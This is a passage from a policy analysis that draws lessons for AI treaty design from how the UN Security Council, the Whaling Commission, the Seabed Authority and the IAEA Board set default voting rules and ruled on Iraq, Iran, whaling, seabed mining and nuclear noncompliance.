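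The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found no direct evidence of military work on biological weapons after 1996. Most of the danger had therefore ended years before the sanctions did, and ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly because of the delay.

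The UN Security Council was right not to clear Iraq in the early 1990s, when Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons program. Later, Iraq had few or no weapons left but still had not given the full account that Resolution 687 demanded. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of his weapons programs once sanctions ended. If only existing weapons mattered, the Council should have cleared Iraq by the late 1990s, but if his intentions mattered too, it had a reason to wait. The resolution did not settle which test applied. Because any permanent member could block the lifting of sanctions, a power known as the reverse veto, the most demanding member decided.

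### Iran: sanctions that returned without a vote to restore them

The Security Council tried the opposite arrangement in 2015, when its resolution 2231 endorsed the Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions. Several parties wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without the consent of Russia and China if Iran broke the deal, so negotiators wrote a procedure known as snapback.

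Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it considered a significant breach. The Council's president then had to call a vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, whereas under an ordinary procedure its veto would have blocked them.

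France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that they believed Iran was in significant breach. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports the British representative as saying that such a notification was enough, so they did not have to persuade the Council that a breach had occurred. On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favor, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

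Sanctions relief for Iran fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. France could have blocked it alone with a veto, even if the other 14 members had supported it. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending relief by six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports the same split, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

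Resolution 2231 also contained the reverse default, under which some restrictions on Iran's arms trade would expire in October 2020 unless the Council extended them. The United States proposed an extension that August. It failed with 2 votes in favor, 2 against and 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Announces Failure to Adopt Text on Iran Sanctions*, and the restrictions lapsed. Supporters of restrictions lost in 2020 for the same reason that supporters of relief lost in 2025, which is that they needed nine votes to pass a resolution and did not get them.

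Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. Russia argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and so could not use its procedure. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018. The Russian envoy Dmitry Polyansky said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). The United States had faced a similar objection in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback and most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant in the deal.

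Resolution 2231's automatic procedure removed the need to win a vote, but the resolution did not assign an independent court or panel to decide whether the procedure's first step was valid. An AI agreement with automatic penalties could run into the same dispute if it let "any affected state" trigger them without defining the term.

Russia and China could also obstruct enforcement, which did require new decisions. Snapback revived a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the committee needed a chair and the panel needed members. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that, at a meeting in March 2026, the United States accused both countries of blocking the committee's work. Russia and China could not stop the meeting itself, because vetoes do not apply to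 procedural votes, and the Council voted 11 to 2 to proceed.

Pakistan's representative said the dispute was also blocking agreement on who should chair the Council's other committees. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). On 17 September, 11 members supported a one-year extension of the expert panel, but Russia and China vetoed it. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed experts for the panel but the Council's members never approved them. The countries that restored the sanctions consider them still in force, but the panel meant to monitor them never started work.

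The United States responded by promoting a monitoring body outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a body could expose violations by countries that deny the sanctions exist, but it could hardly make them comply.

As snapback's drafters intended, Russia and China could not prevent the legal return of the sanctions. But they could prevent much of what was supposed to follow, because the sanctions returned by default while appointments still required agreement. An AI treaty with a similar procedure would need to name its inspectors in advance and keep them in office until the members agreed on replacements. It would also need reliable evidence. In Iran's case, IAEA inspectors could no longer fully monitor the nuclear program by 2026.

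### Whaling: a scientific review without a promised result

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, came closer to the kind of clearance described in AI proposals. Changing its catch limits requires three quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The ban took effect from the 1985–86 season.

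Under the terms of the ban, the commission was to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other catch limits. Its scientific committee spent years developing a method for setting them, the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. The limit falls as the estimates become less certain, and it is zero for any stock below 54% of its estimated original size. The scientists tested the method in 100-year simulations, including cases in which the data were badly wrong.

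The commission did not adopt the committee's recommendation in 1993, and the committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In 1994 the commission accepted the procedure but did not use it to set any limits, because members first wanted a system of inspectors and observers to make sure whalers would obey the limits. Negotiations over that system had stalled by 2007, so the ban stayed in place.

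Whaling countries believe that the majority changed the condition for lifting the ban. They had been told to wait for the science, and when the scientists delivered a cautious procedure for setting catches, other governments asked for something else. Some of those governments openly opposed commercial whaling whatever the state of the stocks, so no procedure could have satisfied them. Because lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes, they needed only slightly more than a quarter to keep it.

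Defenders of the ban can answer that lifting it never depended on the science alone. The 1982 decision required the commission only to *consider* other limits, not to adopt any. A method for calculating a safe catch is also of little use if whalers exceed the limit and lie about their catches. Soviet fleets had done this for decades, as Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s, so the demand for inspectors had a real basis.

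The ban's defenders are right about the text, but the whaling countries have a fair complaint about how other members behaved. Both could be right because the commission had never decided what evidence would be enough to end the ban. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves a similar gap. Its two requirements must be met before the prohibition is lifted, but nobody has promised that meeting them will be enough.

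Later votes show how much the default mattered. In 2006 a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese plan to resume some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Supporters of the ban had about 60% of the votes cast, which was enough to keep it. They would have been ten votes short if the ban had needed a three-quarters vote to renew it.

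The ban also did not bind every country it was meant to restrain. Norway formally objected in 1982, which exempted it under the whaling convention, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Although whale stocks could survive a few countries leaving, a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one capable country left.

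### Deep-sea mining: approval unless the council objects

At the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining in the seabed beyond national waters, opponents must gather enough votes to block a plan that experts have recommended. A company or government that wants to explore or mine submits a plan of work to the authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission. If the commission recommends the plan, the authority's council of 36 states must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of four groups of states, called chambers. If the council takes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

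Three of the chambers have only four members each, representing major consumers, major investors and major exporters of the minerals concerned. A majority of four is three, so two members of one chamber can block a plan's rejection even if the other 34 states on the council want to reject it.

If the expert commission does not recommend a plan, the council can still approve it, but only with two thirds of the votes and no majority against it in any chamber. A favorable recommendation shifts the burden of winning votes from the applicant to its opponents. Companies and governments that invest heavily in a plan can therefore be fairly confident of approval once the commission recommends it, even if most of the council is opposed.

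The authority has granted about 30 exploration contracts under this system. Commercial mining has been much harder to permit because the council must adopt the detailed rules for it by consensus. States that have little chance of rejecting a recommended plan can delay the rules instead. Dozens of governments have called for a ban or a pause on mining.

The Pacific island state of Nauru tried to force a decision in 2021 by invoking a clause that gave the council two years to complete the rules. The council missed the July 2023 deadline. The clause requires the council to consider and provisionally approve an application even without finished rules, but lawyers disagree about whether the council can still reject one. The members had not agreed on rules by the end of their July 2025 session. By then The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had worked with Nauru, had applied to the United States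 for permission. The United States does not belong to the authority.

The deadline increased pressure but did not produce agreement, and it left a dispute about what should happen next. The seabed system also shows that a default in favor of applicants at one stage does not help them if opponents can block an earlier stage. An AI treaty could have a similar problem if it made it easy to clear a system under agreed tests but required consensus to adopt those tests.

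### Choosing a default for AI

These cases suggest several ways to design an AI agreement. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the United States and China each hold a veto and disagree.

| Design | What both powers must agree to | Result if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ban until lifted | Ending the ban | The ban stays |
| Ban with an expiry date | Renewing the ban | The ban ends |
| Temporary clearance with snapback | Starting it, and continuing it after a complaint | It does not start, or it ends |
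| Clearance on expert advice | Rejecting the advice | The system is cleared |

The first two designs can give very different results even when both governments nearly always want a ban. Suppose the council votes every two years, and each government has an independent 90% chance of favoring the ban at each vote. If both must agree to renew the ban, it has an 81% chance of surviving each vote and about a 35% chance of surviving all five votes over ten years. If both must agree to lift it, those chances rise to 99% and about 95%.

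The contrast would probably be less extreme in practice, because governments do not form a fresh opinion every two years. It would almost disappear on a 15-member board that decided by simple majority. If each member had the same 90% chance of favoring the ban, the ban would last ten years more than 99.9% of the time under either default. Drafters who want an expiry date but don't want one government to be able to end the ban should therefore let a simple majority renew it.

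The best argument for an expiry date is that people who want to keep restricting AI would have to keep making their case. The sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so their supporters could keep them in place by doing nothing, even as the evidence changed. Governments may also find it easier to join a ban that lasts five years than one they may never be able to end. But a ban that expires is dangerous if members are slow to renew it or use renewal to bargain over trade, because a developer could finish a forbidden training run during even a short gap.

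Temporary clearance with snapback suits activities that governments can reverse. They could let a company offer a model to the public for six months, and withdraw it if any member reported serious harm, unless the board voted to continue. The chips described by Scher and colleagues, which stop working unless several countries renew their licenses, could enforce such a decision without waiting for a committee. But snapback offers little protection against a system that can escape its developers' control, because it may be too late to withdraw the system by the time a member complains.

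Approving a system by default when experts advise it would stop governments from blocking a safe system out of rivalry. But this rule depends heavily on the experts being right, and a mistake shared across their tests could lead to an unsafe system being cleared. A safer rule would apply the default only when the experts found a system unsafe. That finding would stand unless a large majority of states overruled it, while a favorable finding would still need the states' approval.

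A treaty can set a deadline for the vote without letting the deadline decide the result. It could require the board to vote within 90 days of receiving the experts' assessment, and keep the restriction in place if the vote for clearance failed. MIRI's treaty instead approves requests for some smaller training runs when time runs out. The UN Security Council had to vote on Iran within 30 days of the notification, so its members could not avoid taking a public position. An AI treaty could also require each government to publish what evidence or conduct would change its vote.

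Drafters might also lower the majority needed for clearance as experience accumulates, perhaps from three quarters in the first five years to two thirds later. This would make it harder for a shrinking minority to keep a ban forever. Lowering it to a simple majority would be risky because, under that rule, a single state would have decided whether the whaling ban survived the whaling commission's 2006 vote.

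Anyone who thinks that wrongly permitting superintelligence would be far worse than wrongly refusing it has a strong reason to favor a ban that lasts until lifted. When competent judges split, it is usually because the evidence is disputed, and for such a person that is a good reason to refuse. This reasoning is weaker when the split comes from rivalry between governments, because a government's refusal is then weak evidence about the system. A board could reduce that problem by stating in advance which results would be enough for clearance.

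## Whether boards of states follow the evidence: the record of the IAEA

Since 1991, governments on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have ruled on inspectors' reports that states broke their nuclear commitments. The nine main cases concern breaches, where deadlock helps the accused state. But a board deciding whether to clear AI systems would face the same temptation to judge friends and rivals by different standards, and the IAEA's record gives some idea of how often governments resist it.

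### How the Board rules on a breach

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors check that the country's nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out what should happen when inspectors find a problem.

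1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board calls on the state to correct any noncompliance that the Board finds to have occurred.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment. The IAEA can also suspend the state's membership rights.

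The report to the Security Council, which diplomats call a referral, is the most serious step because the Council can impose sanctions and the IAEA cannot. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board to make a finding or a referral.

Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. If all 35 members attended and 20 abstained, eight votes would be enough. The Board often avoids voting. Its chair then sums up the discussion, and no government has to go on record for or against a ruling.

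Neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreements define noncompliance. The IAEA's glossary gives examples, such as diverting nuclear material, failing to declare it and obstructing inspectors. But many states make mistakes in their reports that are too small to refer to the Security Council, so the Board has to decide when a failure is serious enough to count as noncompliance.

The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state if the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, even if nobody has shown that any did. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty blurs a similar distinction.

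Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, observes that no case has followed the simple path in the Statute. He adds that in 2003 the secretariat decided it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports. It can describe what a state did and leave the Board to decide what to call it.

### What the Board did in nine cases

The table gives votes in the order for, against and abstaining. The times run roughly from when the main evidence reached the IAEA.

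| Case | What the IAEA learned | Time to a ruling | Ruling | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret uranium enrichment program | Weeks | Noncompliance, by a large majority | Yes |
| Romania, 1992 | The former regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium | Weeks | Noncompliance, without a vote | For information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Signs of undeclared plutonium, and refusal to admit inspectors to two sites | Under a year | Noncompliance, 28–2–4 | Yes |
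| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons program, which Libya had given up | Under three months | Noncompliance, by consensus | For information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Secret enrichment and plutonium experiments | Three months | No finding, chair's summary | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium and small experiments | Months | No finding, chair's summary | No |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Secret enrichment work over 18 years | 22 months | Noncompliance, 22–1–12 | Yes, 27–3–5 |
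| Syria, 2011 | A bombed building that was very likely a reactor | Three years | Noncompliance, 17–6–11 | Yes |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Undeclared material at three sites | About six years | Noncompliance, 19–3–11 | Yes, 23–3–8 |

The Board ruled fastest when hardly anyone disputed the facts. Iraq had just lost a war and had to admit inspectors. Romania had new leaders and Libya had changed its policy, which gave both governments reasons to cooperate. Syria and Iran contested the evidence, and their cases took years.

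Later evidence has not cleared any state that the Board found in noncompliance, including Syria and Iran, which still reject the findings against them. The Board's clearest failures have been ruling late or not ruling at all. This record is reassuring for states that fear a board will invent breaches, but less so for states that had to live with the danger from a noncompliant neighbor while the Board waited.

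The voting rule also affected the results. The next table shows what the results of the four contested findings would have been under other rules, assuming no member would have changed its vote.

| Rule | North Korea 1993 | Iran 2005 | Syria 2011 | Iran 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of all members (18) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
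| Two thirds of votes cast | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of all members (24) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Majority, with a veto for China | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Counting abstentions makes a much larger difference than raising the majority from one half to two thirds of the votes cast. Governments often abstain to avoid offending either side, so a rule that counts only votes for and against lets the Board act without their support. The 17 members that voted against Syria were fewer than half of the Board. In a vote on clearance, the same rule could let a minority of members lift a restriction, as it could under MIRI's draft treaty.

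### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Three cases that reached the Board within about two years are the best test of whether it treats states equally. All three states had failed to report nuclear material and activities that their safeguards agreements required them to report.

South Korea disclosed in August 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The experiments had yielded only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77%, close to weapons grade. Scientists had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not authorized the laser work.

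South Korea's disclosure was only partly spontaneous. The country had recently brought into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, so they might well have discovered the experiments anyway. It had turned down earlier requests to visit the laser laboratories.

Egypt's failures were less striking. The IAEA began asking questions after its staff noticed papers published by Egyptian nuclear scientists. Egypt had not declared some of its uranium and had irradiated small samples without telling the inspectors. The Director General called Egypt's repeated failures to report a matter of concern. For both countries, the chair summed up the Board's concerns, and the Board made no finding of noncompliance.

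Iran's activities were much more extensive. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden a centrifuge enrichment program for 18 years and a laser enrichment program for 12. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, separated a small amount of plutonium and repeatedly changed its account. It was also building an underground plant at Natanz with room for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

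The Board had a reasonable case for treating Iran differently from South Korea and Egypt. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in production, and South Korea had separated less than one ten-thousandth of that. Neither South Korea nor Egypt was building a secret enrichment plant, and both cooperated once the investigation was under way, whereas Iran kept misleading inspectors. A government that wanted to prevent new nuclear arsenals had good reason to worry most about Iran.

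But this defense is inconsistent with how the Board treated Romania. Romania's former regime had separated only a seventh as much plutonium as South Korea had, and its new government had brought the matter to the IAEA itself. The Board still found noncompliance and informed the Security Council, without asking it to act. It did the same in March 2004 with Libya, which was also cooperating. Given these precedents, South Korea's small quantities and cooperation should not have kept the Board from finding it in noncompliance in November 2004.

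Politics better explains the difference. Romania's new leaders lost little when the Board condemned their predecessors, and Libya wanted to show that it had changed. South Korea lobbied hard against a referral, and its allies did not want to put it in the same category as North Korea. Egypt was an influential member of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members hold many seats on the Board.

The Board's treatment of Iran also changed, though the evidence of its breaches had barely changed. In November 2003 the Board had the full report but avoided the word "noncompliance". Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a formal finding might have ended the arrangement. The Board made its finding only in September 2005, citing the breaches described in the 2003 report. The difference was that Iran had since restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment,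 which its safeguards agreement allowed it to do under inspection.

Critics on both sides can therefore accuse the Board of bias, with some merit. Iran can say that the finding punished it for something its safeguards agreement allowed, and Iran's opponents can say that the Board ignored serious breaches for almost two years to protect a negotiation.

Governments also put pressure on one another. Shortly before the vote on referring Iran in February 2006, the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, warned that a planned US-Indian nuclear agreement would fail in Congress if India did not support the United States. India voted for the referral and insisted that the decision was its own. The motion would have passed without India's vote, but on a more evenly divided board such a threat could have decided the result.

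### The finding of June 2025

The latest case began in 2019, when inspectors asked Iran to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons program that ran until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran says its nuclear program is entirely peaceful.

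In May 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution cited Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly with the IAEA, but deferred any referral to the UN Security Council.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the IAEA's November 2026 report, which describes what followed. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board demanded a report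 on Iran's uranium before each of its quarterly meetings, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June, the Board passed another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, demanding access and complete information about Iran's enriched uranium. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* reports that the resolution still did not make a referral but kept that option open. The members voted in private, and the public learned the result from anonymous diplomats.

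On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral, as they had against the June resolution. Another member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions. The referral came 15 months after the finding, whereas in 2005–06 it took a little over four months.

By then the IAEA had a more urgent problem than old traces of uranium. Its inspectors did not know what had become of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. In the November report, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it did not show that Iran had.

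Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". But the United States and its European allies told the Board on 19 November that no technical reason prevented inspectors from going in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The inspectors had worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter.

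The evidence supports the Board's concern about the missing uranium whichever side is right about access, because inspectors cannot account for material they have not seen. But the Board's role as judge is awkward when one of the resolution's sponsors has bombed the sites that the accused state must open. A resolution on noncompliance tends to conflate who caused the gap in the evidence, which bears on blame, with how large the gap is, which bears on danger.

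### What the Security Council did with the referral

The Security Council met the day after the referral to discuss its committee on Iranian sanctions. The committee had not met in the year since the UN sanctions returned, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia's envoy, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow new sanctions "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed the committee's expert panel.

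The Council took up Iran's nuclear program again on 27 October. Russia and China voted against the agenda, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but the other 11 members voted for it, which was enough to adopt it. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify* (News, 2026) reports that Grossi then asked Iran for the information and access his inspectors needed. According to the Iranian news agency ABNA, China's representative, Fu Cong, replied that the Council and the IAEA should no longer be examining the case, because the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal had expired a year earlier. The Council is not known to have adopted a resolution in response to the referral.

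In 2006, Russia and China voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2026 they opposed the referral, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), their opposition made the Council unlikely to act. They had also opposed Syria's referral in 2011, and the Council took no action.

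The IAEA's board can therefore overrule the great powers by majority vote only until a case reaches the UN Security Council, where they have vetoes. An AI treaty with a majority-voting board would have the same weakness if it relied on the Security Council to punish breaches. The board's decision to clear a laboratory to train a model would not have this weakness, because the laboratory could go ahead without any action by the Council.

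### Whether clearer rules would help

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, considers the Board's rulings inconsistent. He believes that its failure to find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance set a bad precedent, and he wants clearer criteria for when a breach counts as noncompliance. States would then know what to expect, and governments would find it harder to protect their allies.

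Findlay doubts that better definitions would end the disagreements. He argues that nobody can make the process automatic, because every definition will be hard to apply in borderline cases, where a state's conduct is suspicious but the evidence is not damning. He approves of the secretariat's decision that it no longer has to use the word "non-compliance". He thinks the secretariat should provide accurate technical reports and the Board should take responsibility for the finding.

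Each argument fits some cases better than others. A definition would have helped with South Korea, since nobody disputed that its scientists had enriched uranium without reporting it. It would have helped little with Syria, where the dispute was about what had stood on a site before Israel bombed it and Syria cleared away the ruins. Similarly, an AI treaty could define an unauthorized training run precisely, but that would not show what had happened in a data center that nobody had been able to inspect.

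Findlay's division of labor also makes it easier for governments to avoid a ruling. If the secretariat leaves out the word "noncompliance" and the Board issues only a chair's summary, nobody decides whether the state complied. The Board could have treated states more equally and still kept its flexibility by deciding on noncompliance separately from punishment. It did this for Romania and Libya, when it found noncompliance but informed the Security Council without asking for action, and it could have done the same for South Korea.

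The American law professor Daniel Joyner raises the more basic objection that the IAEA has been applying the wrong legal standard. He argues that a safeguards agreement lets inspectors verify the material a state has declared but gives them much less authority to search for undeclared activities than the IAEA claims. On his reading, a state does not break its agreement merely because inspectors still have questions about its past.

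The IAEA replies that the agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. The Board has taken this position since the early 1990s, after Iraq ran a secret program alongside the sites that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA has the stronger argument, because otherwise a state could keep material from inspectors simply by not declaring it. But Joyner's objection is a good reason for drafters to settle the matter in the text. If an AI treaty covered only declared chips, a state could keep chips from inspectors in the same way.

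Iran, Russia and China said in September 2026 that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. Before the June vote, Araghchi had written to the foreign ministers of the Board's members, warning them not to let the United States use the IAEA as a political instrument. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that he reminded them how quickly the attacks had followed the finding of June 2025.

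The timing gives governments a reason to hesitate before voting for such a finding, though it does not show that the finding was wrong or that the Board's members intended it to justify a war. A member that believed Iran had broken its agreement might still abstain if it expected another state to treat the finding as permission to bomb. Some of the 11 abstentions in 2025 may therefore reflect fear of the consequences more than views of the evidence. Members of an AI board could be similarly reluctant to find that a state had secretly built a dangerous system, especially under a treaty that allows military strikes.

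### Rulings in a state's favor

The IAEA also makes favorable findings, which are closer to an AI clearance. The most important is the "broader conclusion", in which the secretariat states that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To qualify, the country must have a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the secretariat must have found no sign that the country diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities there.

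For each country, a team of specialists compares the government's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research. Senior safeguards staff then review the team's work, and the Director General reports the conclusions to the Board once a year. Governments discuss the report, but they do not vote on the conclusion about each country.

A country that receives the broader conclusion can usually expect fewer routine inspections. If the secretariat is not yet satisfied, it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use, and it continues its evaluation. The country stays under fuller inspection in the meantime, but nobody has to accuse it of anything. South Korea received its first broader conclusion in 2008, less than four years after the Board discussed its secret experiments.

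Experts can make these rulings with little trouble partly because not much depends on any one of them. Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had drawn some kind of conclusion for 179 states in the previous year. Most of those states have no nuclear activities that worry anyone, and the secretariat can reconsider its conclusion a year later. The same method would suit AI systems that governments can easily withdraw, but would suit a first superintelligence much less well, because a year might be too long to wait to correct a mistake.

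The broader conclusion also depends on finding no evidence of wrongdoing, which is reassuring only to the extent that inspectors searched thoroughly. Findlay complains that the IAEA has used general assessments to hide the troubling records of some states, and he wants it to publish the full annual report with more detail on each country. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the inspectors had been. Publication would matter even more for an AI clearance, because researchers in other countries might notice a test that the official assessors had left out.

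The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to give the broader conclusion more weight. Some restrictions were to end after eight years, or earlier if the secretariat reached the broader conclusion for Iran. Iran could therefore obtain relief without that conclusion by waiting eight years. This made sense as a diplomatic compromise, but in an AI treaty the same clause would eventually permit a system that nobody had shown to be safe.

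### How the Board closed Iran's file

The Board's best-known favorable ruling was more political. When Iran and the major powers concluded the nuclear deal in July 2015, Iran also agreed with the IAEA on a timetable for addressing questions about its past weapons research. Iran had until 15 August to provide explanations and until 15 October to answer follow-up questions, and the Director General had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

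On 2 December, Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 to develop skills relevant to a nuclear weapon, and that some activities had continued afterwards. He found that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain technical abilities, and he had no credible sign of any such work after 2009. He did not accept everything Iran had told him, including its explanation of a building at the Parchin military site, which the evidence did not support.

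On 15 December the Board decided by consensus to close its consideration of the matter. It noted that Iran and the IAEA had completed the steps in the timetable, but it did not rule that Iran had told the truth or kept all its promises. The decision removed an obstacle to the deal, which took effect the following month.

Supporters of the decision can argue that the Board was right to accept an incomplete account of the past, because the weapons work was mostly more than a decade old and the deal would limit what Iran could do next. If the Board had insisted on a full confession, it might have lost both those limits and the inspections that came with them.

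In 2018 Israel seized a large collection of Iranian documents about the weapons program, and the IAEA went on to investigate undeclared sites. Iran objected that the Board had already closed these matters in 2015. The 2015 decision had clearly ended the Board's discussion, but it was much less clear about what Iran no longer had to explain. The IAEA answered that it still had to account for any undeclared nuclear material, however old, and its investigation led to the finding of June 2025.

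When governments that normally disagree all support the same ruling, the evidence may have persuaded them, or each may have seen some advantage in the ruling. Before this vote, the major powers had spent two years negotiating the deal and wanted it to succeed, and no Board member stood in the way. If the United States and China agreed to clear an AI system as part of a larger bargain, other states would need to see the evidence before the agreement could reassure them much.

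### What an AI board could copy from the IAEA

The IAEA's practice suggests three rules for an AI board. The board should be required to vote on a written question, such as whether a laboratory has shown that its system meets the agreed condition. Each member should publish its vote and reasons. Together, these would make it harder to give a friendly state a vague summary and a hostile one a formal finding. Finally, the board should decide whether a state has broken the rules before it decides how to respond, so that members who oppose punishment can still acknowledge a breach.

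Under the safeguards agreements, the IAEA's Board may act without proof of diversion if inspectors cannot verify that a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. An AI treaty could likewise bar clearance whenever assessors lacked the access they needed, whatever the reason. If a company's records burned in a fire, the assessors would not know whether its system was safe, but the company would have done nothing wrong, so a refusal should not count as a finding of breach.

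Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the amounts with those needed for a bomb. Their disputes are mostly about whether they have seen everything. Assessors of an advanced AI system would lack this advantage, because they could have complete access to the system and still disagree about how it would behave in a situation nobody had tested.

The IAEA's record is least informative about the cases that would matter most. The NPT allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep nuclear weapons, and inspectors see only the civilian sites that these countries volunteer. The Board has therefore never had to rule on whether one of them had broken a promise not to build nuclear weapons. It gave South Korea the benefit of the doubt over less than a gram of plutonium. The first serious request to clear a superintelligence would probably come from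 a company in the United States or China, and the board deciding it would face far more pressure than the IAEA's Board did over South Korea.

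## Whether expert bodies stay independent when their findings have consequences

If the IAEA's Board had to accept whatever its inspectors reported, governments would have less reason to lobby the Board and more reason to lobby the inspectors. Giving experts the power to decide therefore exposes them to the pressure that states now put on one another. An expert body can go wrong in four ways. Governments or companies may appoint people who already favor one answer (biased appointment), press the experts or their managers to change a finding (pressure), or reject a sound finding (political override). The experts may also be free to say what they think and still be mistaken (honest error).

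A safeguard against one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a treaty that obliges states to follow the panel's advice prevents governments from overriding mistaken findings as well as sound ones.

### Pressure: the report on Douma

On 7 April 2018 a suspected chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later, before chemical weapons inspectors from the OPCW had examined the scene, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response. The OPCW's fact-finding mission still had to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon. Three powerful members had already acted on the belief that Syria had, while Syria and Russia denied it.

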